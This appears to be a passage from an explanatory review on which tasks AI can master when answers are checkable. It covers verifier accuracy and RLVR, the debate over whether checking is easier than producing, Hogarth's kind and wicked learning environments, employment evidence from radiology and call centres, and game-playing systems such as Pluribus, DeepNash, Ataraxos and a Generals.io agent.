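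However, their experiments also show that results under the same verifier can differ a lot depending on how answers are proposed. On one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve at first fell well short of the best known construction. The researchers then told it only that a construction of that size was possible, and it eventually found several. It always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. They judged that it excelled at results within reach of existing mathematics that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it was probably the wrong tool where progress needed a deep new idea. AI is now taking over part of people's role in proposing answers. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent runs the whole search, including choosing which earlier attempts to build on, and the verifier only scores the results.

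### One problem or many

In ordinary machine learning, a system that does well only on the problems it was trained on has failed. Wei points out that this kind of failure doesn't matter for an unsolved scientific problem, because people want the answer to that one problem, so the training problem is also the test. For example, AlphaEvolve's record for packing 11 hexagons still stands even if its program is useless for packing 12.

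RLVR instead aims to train a model that can solve new questions. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes a problem that anyone can check while solving it, such as the hexagons, from a set of practice questions that a trainer can check only because the trainer has the answers. A student who meets a new competition question has no answer key, and checking a bare final answer without one is almost as hard as working it out. The model therefore has to apply what it learned in practice.

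The difference affects what "dominating a class of tasks" can mean. With AlphaEvolve, the language model learns nothing permanent. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), all the discovery happens while the model is in use, with no training on the target problem. The same method can set records across a class of problems, but somebody has to set up a verifier and run a new search for each one. Setup usually took Georgiev and colleagues a few hours at most, and for one simple problem they beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model. RLVR costs far more at the start, but it produces a single model that can attempt new questions immediately, though its answers may be wrong.

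### How good the verifier has to be

Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at a hard problem and 0.1% of them succeed, giving about 10 correct answers and 9,990 wrong ones. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 0.1% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 10 of each. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, even though the verifier judges 99.9% of the attempts correctly.

This gets worse as problems get harder. If the system succeeded only once in a million attempts, the same verifier would pass about 1,000 wrong answers for every correct one. A verifier is useful for picking out solutions only if it makes mistakes much less often than the system succeeds. A second check can sometimes solve this problem. When only 20 of 10,000 answers pass the verifier, for example, an expert can read those 20.

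The same verifier would be excellent for training. Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier's quality as

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of correct answers it rejects)

and show that, in their model, training improves accuracy whenever *J* is above zero, goes nowhere at zero and makes the model worse below it. In the example, *J* is 0.999. Correct answers always earn the reward and wrong ones hardly ever do, so correct answers become more common. Once the system succeeds 10% of the time, 10,000 attempts give 1,000 correct answers and only nine false ones.

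Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that one model rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the scores for 40% of the training questions. With correct scores, it reached 76%. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. The formula also assumes that errors are random. If wrong answers pass because of a feature the model can learn to produce, training makes that feature more common, and according to the survey, such errors do much more damage than random ones.

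Real verifiers also reject correct answers. A simple program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, programs that compared mathematical answers with a key almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 7% to 14% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of the correct ones. These rejections waste good attempts, but a search that needs only one correct answer can still succeed after losing some.

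### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth challenged the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Many people get this intuition from NP, a class of problems in computer science, such as solving certain equations, where finding a solution may be very hard but checking one is easy. Wentworth pointed out that NP is by definition roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than producing for problems in general.

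His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But checking answers is impossible in general, because no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

One commenter replied that checking is hard only in borderline cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if you can't tell whether a program stops, you can ask for one that obviously does. Other commenters would require the producer to supply evidence. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that the result is a product of two primes is hard unless the producer also provides the factors.

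Asking again works less well against someone who is trying to fool you. One counter-reply was that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary or when something must hold for every possible input. Security has both features. Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of easy checking, because it takes engineers years to build and any user can quickly see whether it works. The owner also wants the site to keep everyone's passwords safe from a clever attacker, but a user can't see whether it does.

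The defender of checking answered that a specific security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and that an attacker can prove it exists by breaking in. One AI system could therefore look for flaws in another's work. Another commenter objected that confirming and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. That objection seems right where a single missed flaw would be a disaster, and much less important where the buyer can tolerate a few.

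None of this refutes verifier's law, which applies only to tasks that are easy to verify. Wei himself lists tasks that are harder to check than to do, such as writing an essay full of factual claims. The dispute is about how much valuable work the law covers. Everyday experience may be a poor guide to that because, as the counter-reply noted, people tend to outsource the work that is easiest to check.

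### Making the check cheaper in advance

Few tasks are easy to check, but Wei argues that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Marking a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check code without reading it. Someone has to produce the key or the tests only once, and a computer can then reuse them any number of times.

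DeepSeek's training shows how much work it can take to prepare answer keys and tests. The number of training steps and passes through the data implies about 208,000 different questions, so each key or set of tests graded only about 26 answers on average. Mathematics and programming were convenient partly because people had already written many exercises with solutions. Most kinds of office work have no comparable collection. Someone must also know the answer already to write a key, so keys can help train a model for open problems but can't check its solutions to them.

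Tests tend to let wrong answers through, which is the opposite of the weakness answer keys have. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave a popular set of programming exercises 80 times as many tests, after which models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. Where no tests exist, *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that a language model could write some from the task description and then search for code that passes them. That would make checking easy almost anywhere in software if the tests were reliable. But in one study in the survey, language models wrote tests to fill gaps in existing ones, and 62% of the new tests rejected a known correct solution.

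For some tasks, no amount of preparation makes answers much easier to check. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Proposing it takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years, and nobody can write an answer key before then.

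## The view that such tasks are rare and jobs are more than tasks

Sceptics think most valuable work is more like judging that diet than like playing chess, because results come late, come only for some of the choices people make, or mislead. In 2001 the decision researcher Robin Hogarth called this the difference between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the action that caused it, and "wicked" ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

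Hogarth's main example was a physician in early twentieth-century New York with a reputation for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was infecting the patients with his unwashed hands. Every result confirmed his method, so more practice could only have made him more confident.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the idea more precise in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case a larger sample may not help.

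Their example is hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants and hires the 50 who score highest on a test. Forty of them do well, so the test looks excellent. But if 38 of the 50 rejected applicants would also have done well, the test is nearly useless, and the firm will never find out. Other mismatches are just as hard to notice. The firm may give its high scorers the best mentors, which improves their results, or the local university may lower its admission standards without the manager realising that the applicants have changed.

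An AI system trained on a company's hiring records will have these same gaps, and a million more records of the same kind wouldn't fill them. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it could try moves that looked bad and learn from the results, and it practised under the same rules that applied in matches.

### Regular cues and clear feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, though they had expected to disagree. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions are often right. The first condition is that the environment is regular enough for identifiable cues to predict what will happen, which they call high validity. The second is that the expert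 has had enough practice to learn the cues, with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Chess and poker meet both conditions. A good poker bet often loses but pays off on average, and a player sees thousands of hands. Share prices fail the first condition, because a price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Long-range political forecasts fail it too. In a large study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers.

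Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that put personnel selectors, the people who choose whom to hire, among the occupations where experienced people perform poorly, alongside stockbrokers and court judges. Kahneman had himself assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would succeed, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless.

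Strategy is a mixed case. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as uncertain but regular enough that good moves improve the odds. But generals can't fight thousands of wars for practice, and many business leaders who succeeded by following their intuition were probably just lucky.

These conditions describe when to trust people, which is a problem for using them to forecast AI. Kahneman and Klein themselves report that simple statistical formulas often beat experts where cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, the formulas did better in 63 and the experts in eight, with no clear difference in the rest. In another study, a researcher fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' past diagnoses, and the formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they copied. The formulas had no extra knowledge, but they treated similar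 cases the same way every time.

So machines can outperform people even in an unpredictable environment, though a formula can beat every expert and still be wrong much of the time. The formulas also need a reliable measure of the outcome and plenty of similar past cases. The sceptics therefore have a stronger argument when they point to missing or misleading feedback than when they point to unpredictability.

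### Small worlds with known rules

Some AI researchers raised similar doubts soon after AlphaZero appeared. Bratko (2018), in *AlphaZero – What's Missing?*, noted that the whole world of a chess program is 64 squares. Bratko argues that chess is small next to many of the things that biologists and chemists study, so it is deceptive to point out that chess has more possible games than the universe has atoms.

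The rules are also simple and known, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs. Bratko estimated that AlphaZero reached the level of the best human chess players in an hour and a half, after about 6.9 million games. That is close to the 7.1 million games in a database of nearly every important game people have ever played. A hospital, by contrast, can't produce patients with a given disease on demand. Bratko also described a tracked robot that had to learn without an accurate simulator. Its builders could run only a limited number of trials because each one took time and wore the robot down.

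The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that "games are a very, very unusual thing." Chelsea Finn, then training robot arms at Berkeley, said in the same article that all the recent successes had come in settings that people could simulate perfectly. A simulated arm could learn basic physics, but not the details of how surfaces touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap took practice in the real world.

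How small a world is depends partly on how engineers describe it. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, considered a robot looking for an office in a building it has never seen. It can't look ahead as AlphaZero does, because it doesn't know where the walls are. Stein and his colleagues had a simulated robot plan in much larger moves by choosing which unexplored opening to try next, using learned estimates of how likely each was to lead to the goal. It arrived much faster than a robot that treated all unknown space as empty. But describing a building by its unexplored openings would be useless for washing dishes, and Stein considered how a machine could find such descriptions for itself an open question.

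Tasks that resemble games can be rare and still matter a great deal. Quanta suggested in 2018 that protein folding was one of the few such tasks, and AlphaFold's makers later won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures.

### Skill that practice can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told Quanta that he would be careful not to overestimate what these games mean for AI or for jobs, because "humans are not very good at games". He argued more broadly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's skill at a task depends on how much knowledge its builders put in and how much it has practised, so a developer with unlimited practice data can bring a system to almost any level of skill. Skill gained this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle a task it hasn't practised. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill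 at new tasks.

AlphaZero shows how much more practice an AI system can need than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need about 10,000 hours to acquire their skill. At one game an hour, that would be 10,000 games, and AlphaZero needed nearly 700 times as many.

This objection applies to work where new situations keep arising, but not to chess, where developers can buy the practice an AI needs. Kahneman and Klein describe chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. Firefighters, by contrast, may have to enter a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. A narrow system trained on millions of simulated house fires could easily fail there. This objection may apply less to general models, which train on many kinds of task at once.

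### What happens to a job when a machine takes part of it

Even if AI did best at every task with a reliable score, most jobs would still combine those tasks with others that nobody scores. When AI lowers the cost of the scored tasks, the whole service becomes cheaper or faster. Customers may then want more of it, which would increase the amount of unscored work.

Whether employment falls depends on two numbers. If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours that each unit of work requires, and the amount of work grows by a factor *g*, the number of workers changes by a factor of

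(1 − *s*) × *g*

provided the other hours per unit stay the same. Employment falls only if *g* is less than 1/(1 − *s*). If AI takes over a third of the hours, demand has to grow by half to keep everyone employed. If it takes over 80%, demand has to grow fivefold.

Sceptics most often cite radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that software would soon outperform doctors at interpreting scans, and urged people to "stop training radiologists now". It was reasonable to expect replacement in radiology, since the images are digital and the work looks like pattern recognition. In 2017 the model CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models.

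*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. It puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, while *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) puts it at $571,000. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists were still in demand in November 2026.

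A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more time supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpreting, the number of scans would have to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist busy. Similar growth happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors no longer had to wait three days for a result.

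The 36% may not apply to most radiologists, though. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work from home and do little but read images. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, demand would have to grow tenfold.

### Other reasons radiologists kept their jobs

AI may not even dominate the scored part yet. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Developers often train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, the same kind of mismatch with practice that makes hiring wicked, since hospitals also see blurry images and mild disease.

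In the 1990s, early software for detecting breast cancer improved doctors' accuracy in trials, and by 2010 American clinics used such software on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In another study, doctors using the software caught barely half of the cancers, while a different group reading the same films without it caught 68%. The doctors using the software seemed to take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

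Recent accuracy figures for AI in radiology are mixed. On 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best general model, GPT-5, 30%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the size of that gap is out of date. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (July 2026) reported a score of 0.65 for AI in radiology, the lowest of any specialty, against 0.95 in neurology. Models built for a single question can do well. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reported on one that, on scans from outside its training data, would rate a prostate scan with cancer as more likely to show cancer than a scan without it about 89% of the time.

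Scoring radiologists isn't simple either. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists read 80 hard chest X-rays, all containing an abnormality. They found between 59% and 81% of the abnormalities and agreed with each other only modestly more than chance would predict. Some of the AI systems in the comparison ignored the image, so a good test result doesn't prove that a system can read an X-ray.

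Regulation and insurance also protect radiologists. American regulators require a doctor to sign off on the output of most radiology software, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece in AuntMinnie, quotes him and argues against his view.

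Accuracy, law and the mix of tasks all hindered the replacement of radiologists, so radiology is weaker evidence for the economic argument than sceptics tend to assume. It shows that AI can beat doctors on a benchmark without quickly replacing them, but it doesn't show which obstacle mattered most. The switch from film is better evidence that demand can absorb a big gain in productivity, because no law slowed that change.

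### Why call centres are different

Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest. It had not fallen year on year in any earlier quarter from 2009 on.

The economic argument can explain the difference. People want more scans when scans become faster, but few people want to make more calls about a lost parcel. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed, and that each costs $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with an AI. Answering calls is also most of the job, and no law requires a licensed person to do it. If the number of calls is fixed, *g* is 1, and AI would need to take over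 only about one call in twenty to account for the whole decline.

It isn't certain that AI caused the decline in call centre employment. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that is only suggestive. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

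Evidence from the Philippines seems to point the other way, as its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But that industry does much more than answer phones, and it can grow by taking work from richer countries even while the worldwide total falls. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may contribute to this shift by making it easier to trade labour across languages.

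A 5.3% decline falls far short of AI taking over the work. According to the LessWrong post, customers strongly prefer dealing with humans, and some companies rehired staff soon after letting them go.

### Predictions that could prove the sceptics wrong

Proponents of the two-condition view expect firms to stop employing people for a task once a robust system does all of it more cheaply. Karpathy expects AI to automate the work that people can verify. Sceptics predict that employment in many jobs will hold up for years after AI overtakes people at the part of the job that is scored, even where no law protects the workers. Radiology could test this if regulators and insurers let software read scans alone. If the number of radiologists then fell steeply while the number of scans rose, that would be strong evidence against the economic argument.

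The two sides also disagree about what more practice can do. If the sceptics are right, a system that has mastered a simulator or a set of checkable questions will still lose accuracy in new hospitals and unfamiliar buildings, and more practice of the same kind won't fix this. AI agents should also succeed much less often on whole projects than on the separate tasks inside them, which researchers can test by giving agents real freelance work.

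These are fair tests only if sceptics say in advance which jobs they expect to survive, because it is easy to explain afterwards that radiology had elastic demand and call centres had a fixed number of calls. Estimating *s* and *g* for accountants or translators now, and then seeing how employment in those jobs changes, would be more convincing.

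## Whether the conditions cover all strategy games

People who hold the two-condition view count strategy games as a class that AI can already win. Poker and the board game Stratego are good tests of that claim, because both meet the conditions as fully as chess does. A computer can apply the rules exactly, and nobody disputes who won. But the players hide information from each other, and AlphaZero's kind of search doesn't work in such games. No program beat the best Stratego players until 2025, more than seven years after AlphaZero.

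### Why look-ahead fails when players hide information

AlphaZero chooses a move by estimating the value of the positions it leads to. In poker, unlike in chess, the value of a position depends on how the players reached it and what else they might have done.

Suppose the pot holds $100, and the player to act has a hand that is sure either to win or to lose. She can bet another $100. If she bets only with the winning hand, an opponent who knows this will always fold, and her winning hand earns the $100 in the pot. If she also bluffs with losing hands often enough that the opponent starts to call, her winning hand earns $200 when called. The value of betting with a good hand therefore depends on what she would have done with a bad one.

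There is a best amount of bluffing. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, so if a share *b* of her bets are bluffs, calling gains an average of 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) dollars. This is zero when *b* is one third, so the opponent can't profit from either calling or folding. If she bluffs less than that, the opponent should always fold, and if she bluffs more, the opponent should always call.

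*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. Suppose that player searches one move ahead and assumes the opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all have a value of 0, so the search could choose rock every time. But an opponent who notices can switch to paper, which lowers the value of rock to −1.

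The player needs to choose probabilities instead of a single move. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are the unbeatable strategies that self-play is meant to find. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time.

Simple self-play can fail to find these probabilities. A program that learns to beat its latest version at rock-paper-scissors will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls games with such loops non-transitive.

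### Regret matching

A method called regret matching gets out of this loop by keeping a running total of the player's regret for each alternative, meaning how much better that alternative would have done. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a game. In the first, the player chooses rock and loses a dollar to paper. The player's regret is $1 for paper, which would have tied, and $2 for scissors, which would have won a dollar.

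The player then picks each option with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero.

| Round | Player | Opponent | New regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regrets | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

The probabilities swing widely from round to round, and an opponent who did the same calculations could exploit them. But when two copies of a program learn this way, the average of each copy's probabilities over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

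To see why, suppose player A won an average of *v* per round against player B, and neither player could have improved their average by more than *ε* by repeating a single choice throughout. Then no choice earns A more than *v* + *ε* per round against B's average strategy, and no choice by B holds A's average strategy below *v* − *ε*. Regret matching makes *ε* shrink towards zero as the rounds add up, so an opponent eventually gains almost nothing by trying to exploit either player's average strategy.

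### From rock-paper-scissors to poker

Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this bookkeeping to every decision in a game. After each simulated hand of poker, the program reviews a player's decisions, works out what the other actions would have earned, and adds the differences to its totals. It can do this because in self-play it knows every player's strategy. Brown and Sandholm report that every competitive program for Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, had used some version of the method for at least six years.

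The program Pluribus plays six-player hold'em with no limit on bets. The full game has far too many decision points to handle one by one, so Pluribus considers at most 14 bet sizes at each decision and groups similar hands during training. It computed a rough strategy for the whole game in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

Pluribus then improves on that strategy by searching during play. An earlier program, Libratus, avoided the problem of unreliable values by searching only when it could look ahead to the end of the hand. Pluribus stops sooner, but it assumes that each player can then choose among four ways to continue, including one that folds more often and one that raises more often. A lopsided plan, like always playing rock, would lose to at least one of them. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be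 holding, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

Libratus beat professionals at two-player hold'em in 2017, according to Facebook AI. Two years later, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. If each chip had been worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand. That is a high win rate against players this good, but the standard error was about half the win rate, even after Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to reduce the effect of luck.

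Each Hold'em player has two private cards, so there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands, and a computer can plan for all of them. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. A computer that planned for a billion of them a second would need over 30 million billion years to cover them all. Gabriele Farina, a computer scientist at MIT, says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that poker techniques "definitely could not scale" to Stratego.

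### DeepNash and Ataraxos

DeepMind's program DeepNash uses no search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty makes learning converge instead of cycling, but the policy it converges to is not an equilibrium of the real game. That policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

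Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. With a starting reference of 99.9% heads for both players, the first round settles at 89.6% heads for one and 26.3% for the other. Further rounds approach 50%, and the process provably converges in simple games like this one.

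In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, a website for Stratego players, and ranked third. That made it an expert player but not a superhuman one, and the ranking may overstate its strength because most players had left Gravon by then and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

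These criticisms come from a rival team, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, which *Nature* published in September 2026. Their program, Ataraxos, also learns by self-play with a penalty, but its penalty is for departing from random play. Their main innovation was to reduce the penalty and the size of each learning step together. Both start large, so the program improves quickly without cycling through the same strategies, and later shrink so that it can refine its play. When the team reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved rapidly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

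Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. A third, the belief network, estimates which hidden pieces are which. It can learn this from self-play games because the pieces' true identities are available afterwards. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate arrangements the opponent might have. It plays out each candidate move from these positions for up to 40 turns, with its move network playing both sides, and averages the estimated results. This takes about 1.3 seconds a move and doesn't require a list of all 10^33 arrangements.

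Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the best average, which would bring back the problem with rock. Instead, it looks for the probabilities *π* that maximise

average value under *π* − 0.02 × *D*(*π*, move network) − 0.002 × *D*(*π*, random play)

where *D* measures how much two policies differ. Suppose the move network gives two moves equal probability and the search rates one of them 0.02 higher. Ataraxos will then play the better one about 71% of the time. Without the term for the move network, it would play that move almost every time.

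Sokota and colleagues also tested search without that term. Search normally raised Ataraxos's rating from 2095 to 2218, but search without the term lowered it to 1733. They think the search was exploiting quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. Elo ratings are a rough measure in Stratego, but a gap this large is strong evidence that search can weaken play when players hide information.

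In 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran called the best player ever. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Visitors to that year's World Championship then played 40 games against it and won two.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
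|---|---|---|
| Searches during play | No | Yes |
| Self-play games in training | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World Championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The two programs have never played each other because, according to what DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash's code no longer works. Twenty games against one person also can't rule out a rare weakness, though Niemeijer had a much better chance of finding one than a game program's opponents usually have.

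The same techniques worked in other games, with new networks for each. In Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game matches against three two-time world champions. It won three of them without search. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, it beat the best earlier programs, but Sokota and colleagues didn't test it against people. In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report that a different approach, based on new search techniques, produced the first superhuman program for a form of chess in which players can't see the whole board.

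These results mostly support the two-condition view. Stratego always had an exact simulator and a reliable score, and once researchers had the right algorithm, a university team could afford to train a superhuman player. But finding that algorithm took years, and a forecaster in 2018 could not have used the two conditions to predict how long it would take.

### A score the system can reach

Real-time strategy games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 also hide information, and players act continuously instead of taking turns. The best-known results in these games came with restrictions. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, in matches that allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. An early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II in December 2018, but it could play only one of the game's three factions, on one map. The final version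 played all three and ranked above 99.8% of players, but that is still short of reliably beating the best.

Brown and Sandholm say that people also learned to beat both programs as they gained experience against them. They suggest this may be because neither program's training method was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Neither program learned from wins and losses alone. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and OpenAI Five received extra reward during each game, for example for collecting gold. A program that starts with random moves almost never wins a long, complicated game by accident, so it needs something else to learn from at first.

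Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players, is a clearer example because one researcher built two programs for it. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares. Players gather armies, see only the squares near their own territory, and win by capturing the other general. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes the first program, which Matej Straka built for his master's thesis.

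Straka trained it to imitate 16,320 games involving strong players, which brought it to about 150th place in the rankings. Self-play raised it to about 100th but made it so aggressive that players who defended well could beat it. He then added rewards for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent, and had it practise against several earlier versions of itself. It reached the top 25 but won only about 10% of its games against the best players.

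The second program, described by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used no human games, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It trained for a week on four graphics processors. They report that the program's simulator could run 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor, compared with about 3,500 a second for the old simulator on an ordinary 12-core processor.

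Even at that speed, training on only the win/loss score didn't work at first. In real games the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and a program making random moves rarely captured one, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the generals two to six steps apart, close enough for the program to win by chance. Whenever the program won at least 60% of games against a random opponent, they moved the generals further apart, reaching realistic distances after five stages.

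The finished program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other top human. The results against Mithraaaa leave little doubt that the program is stronger. The results against shimatetsu are weaker evidence, since a player of equal strength would do that well about 3% of the time.

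A reliable score isn't enough if the system never reaches it. Language models have the same difficulty with questions they never answer correctly. The two-condition view could also require that the system can reach the score from where it starts, but reachability isn't a fixed property of the task. Straka and colleagues made the score reachable by changing the starting position. This is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one, since a surgeon, for example, can't begin with operations that are two steps from success.

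Fast training can partly make up for a score that is hard to reach. In a test of extra rewards for land and armies, programs that received the rewards were rated 150 points higher than those that didn't after one day of training, and 90 points higher after two. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training, but they haven't tested this at full scale.

The method was also simple. A study that Straka cites, covering more than 7,000 training runs, found that algorithms based on game theory did no better than general-purpose reinforcement learning in games with hidden information. Researchers had long assumed that these games needed algorithms based on game theory, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. The finding supports the two-condition view, because a method that needs little adjustment for each game is more likely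 to work across the whole class.

### Games with partners

In two-player zero-sum games, the players can also work out equilibrium strategies separately, and those strategies will still form an equilibrium when played against each other. This isn't true in general when there are more than two players or when players share a goal.

Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. If three sellers share a clock face, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 2, 6 and 10. But if two sellers follow the first plan and stand at 12 and 4 while the third follows the second and stands at 2, the third is only two hours from each rival instead of four. Each seller has followed part of an equilibrium, but their combined positions are not an equilibrium.

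Pluribus had no guarantee of success in six-player poker either, but it won. This may be because poker players have little need to coordinate, and the rules forbid them from agreeing on plans.

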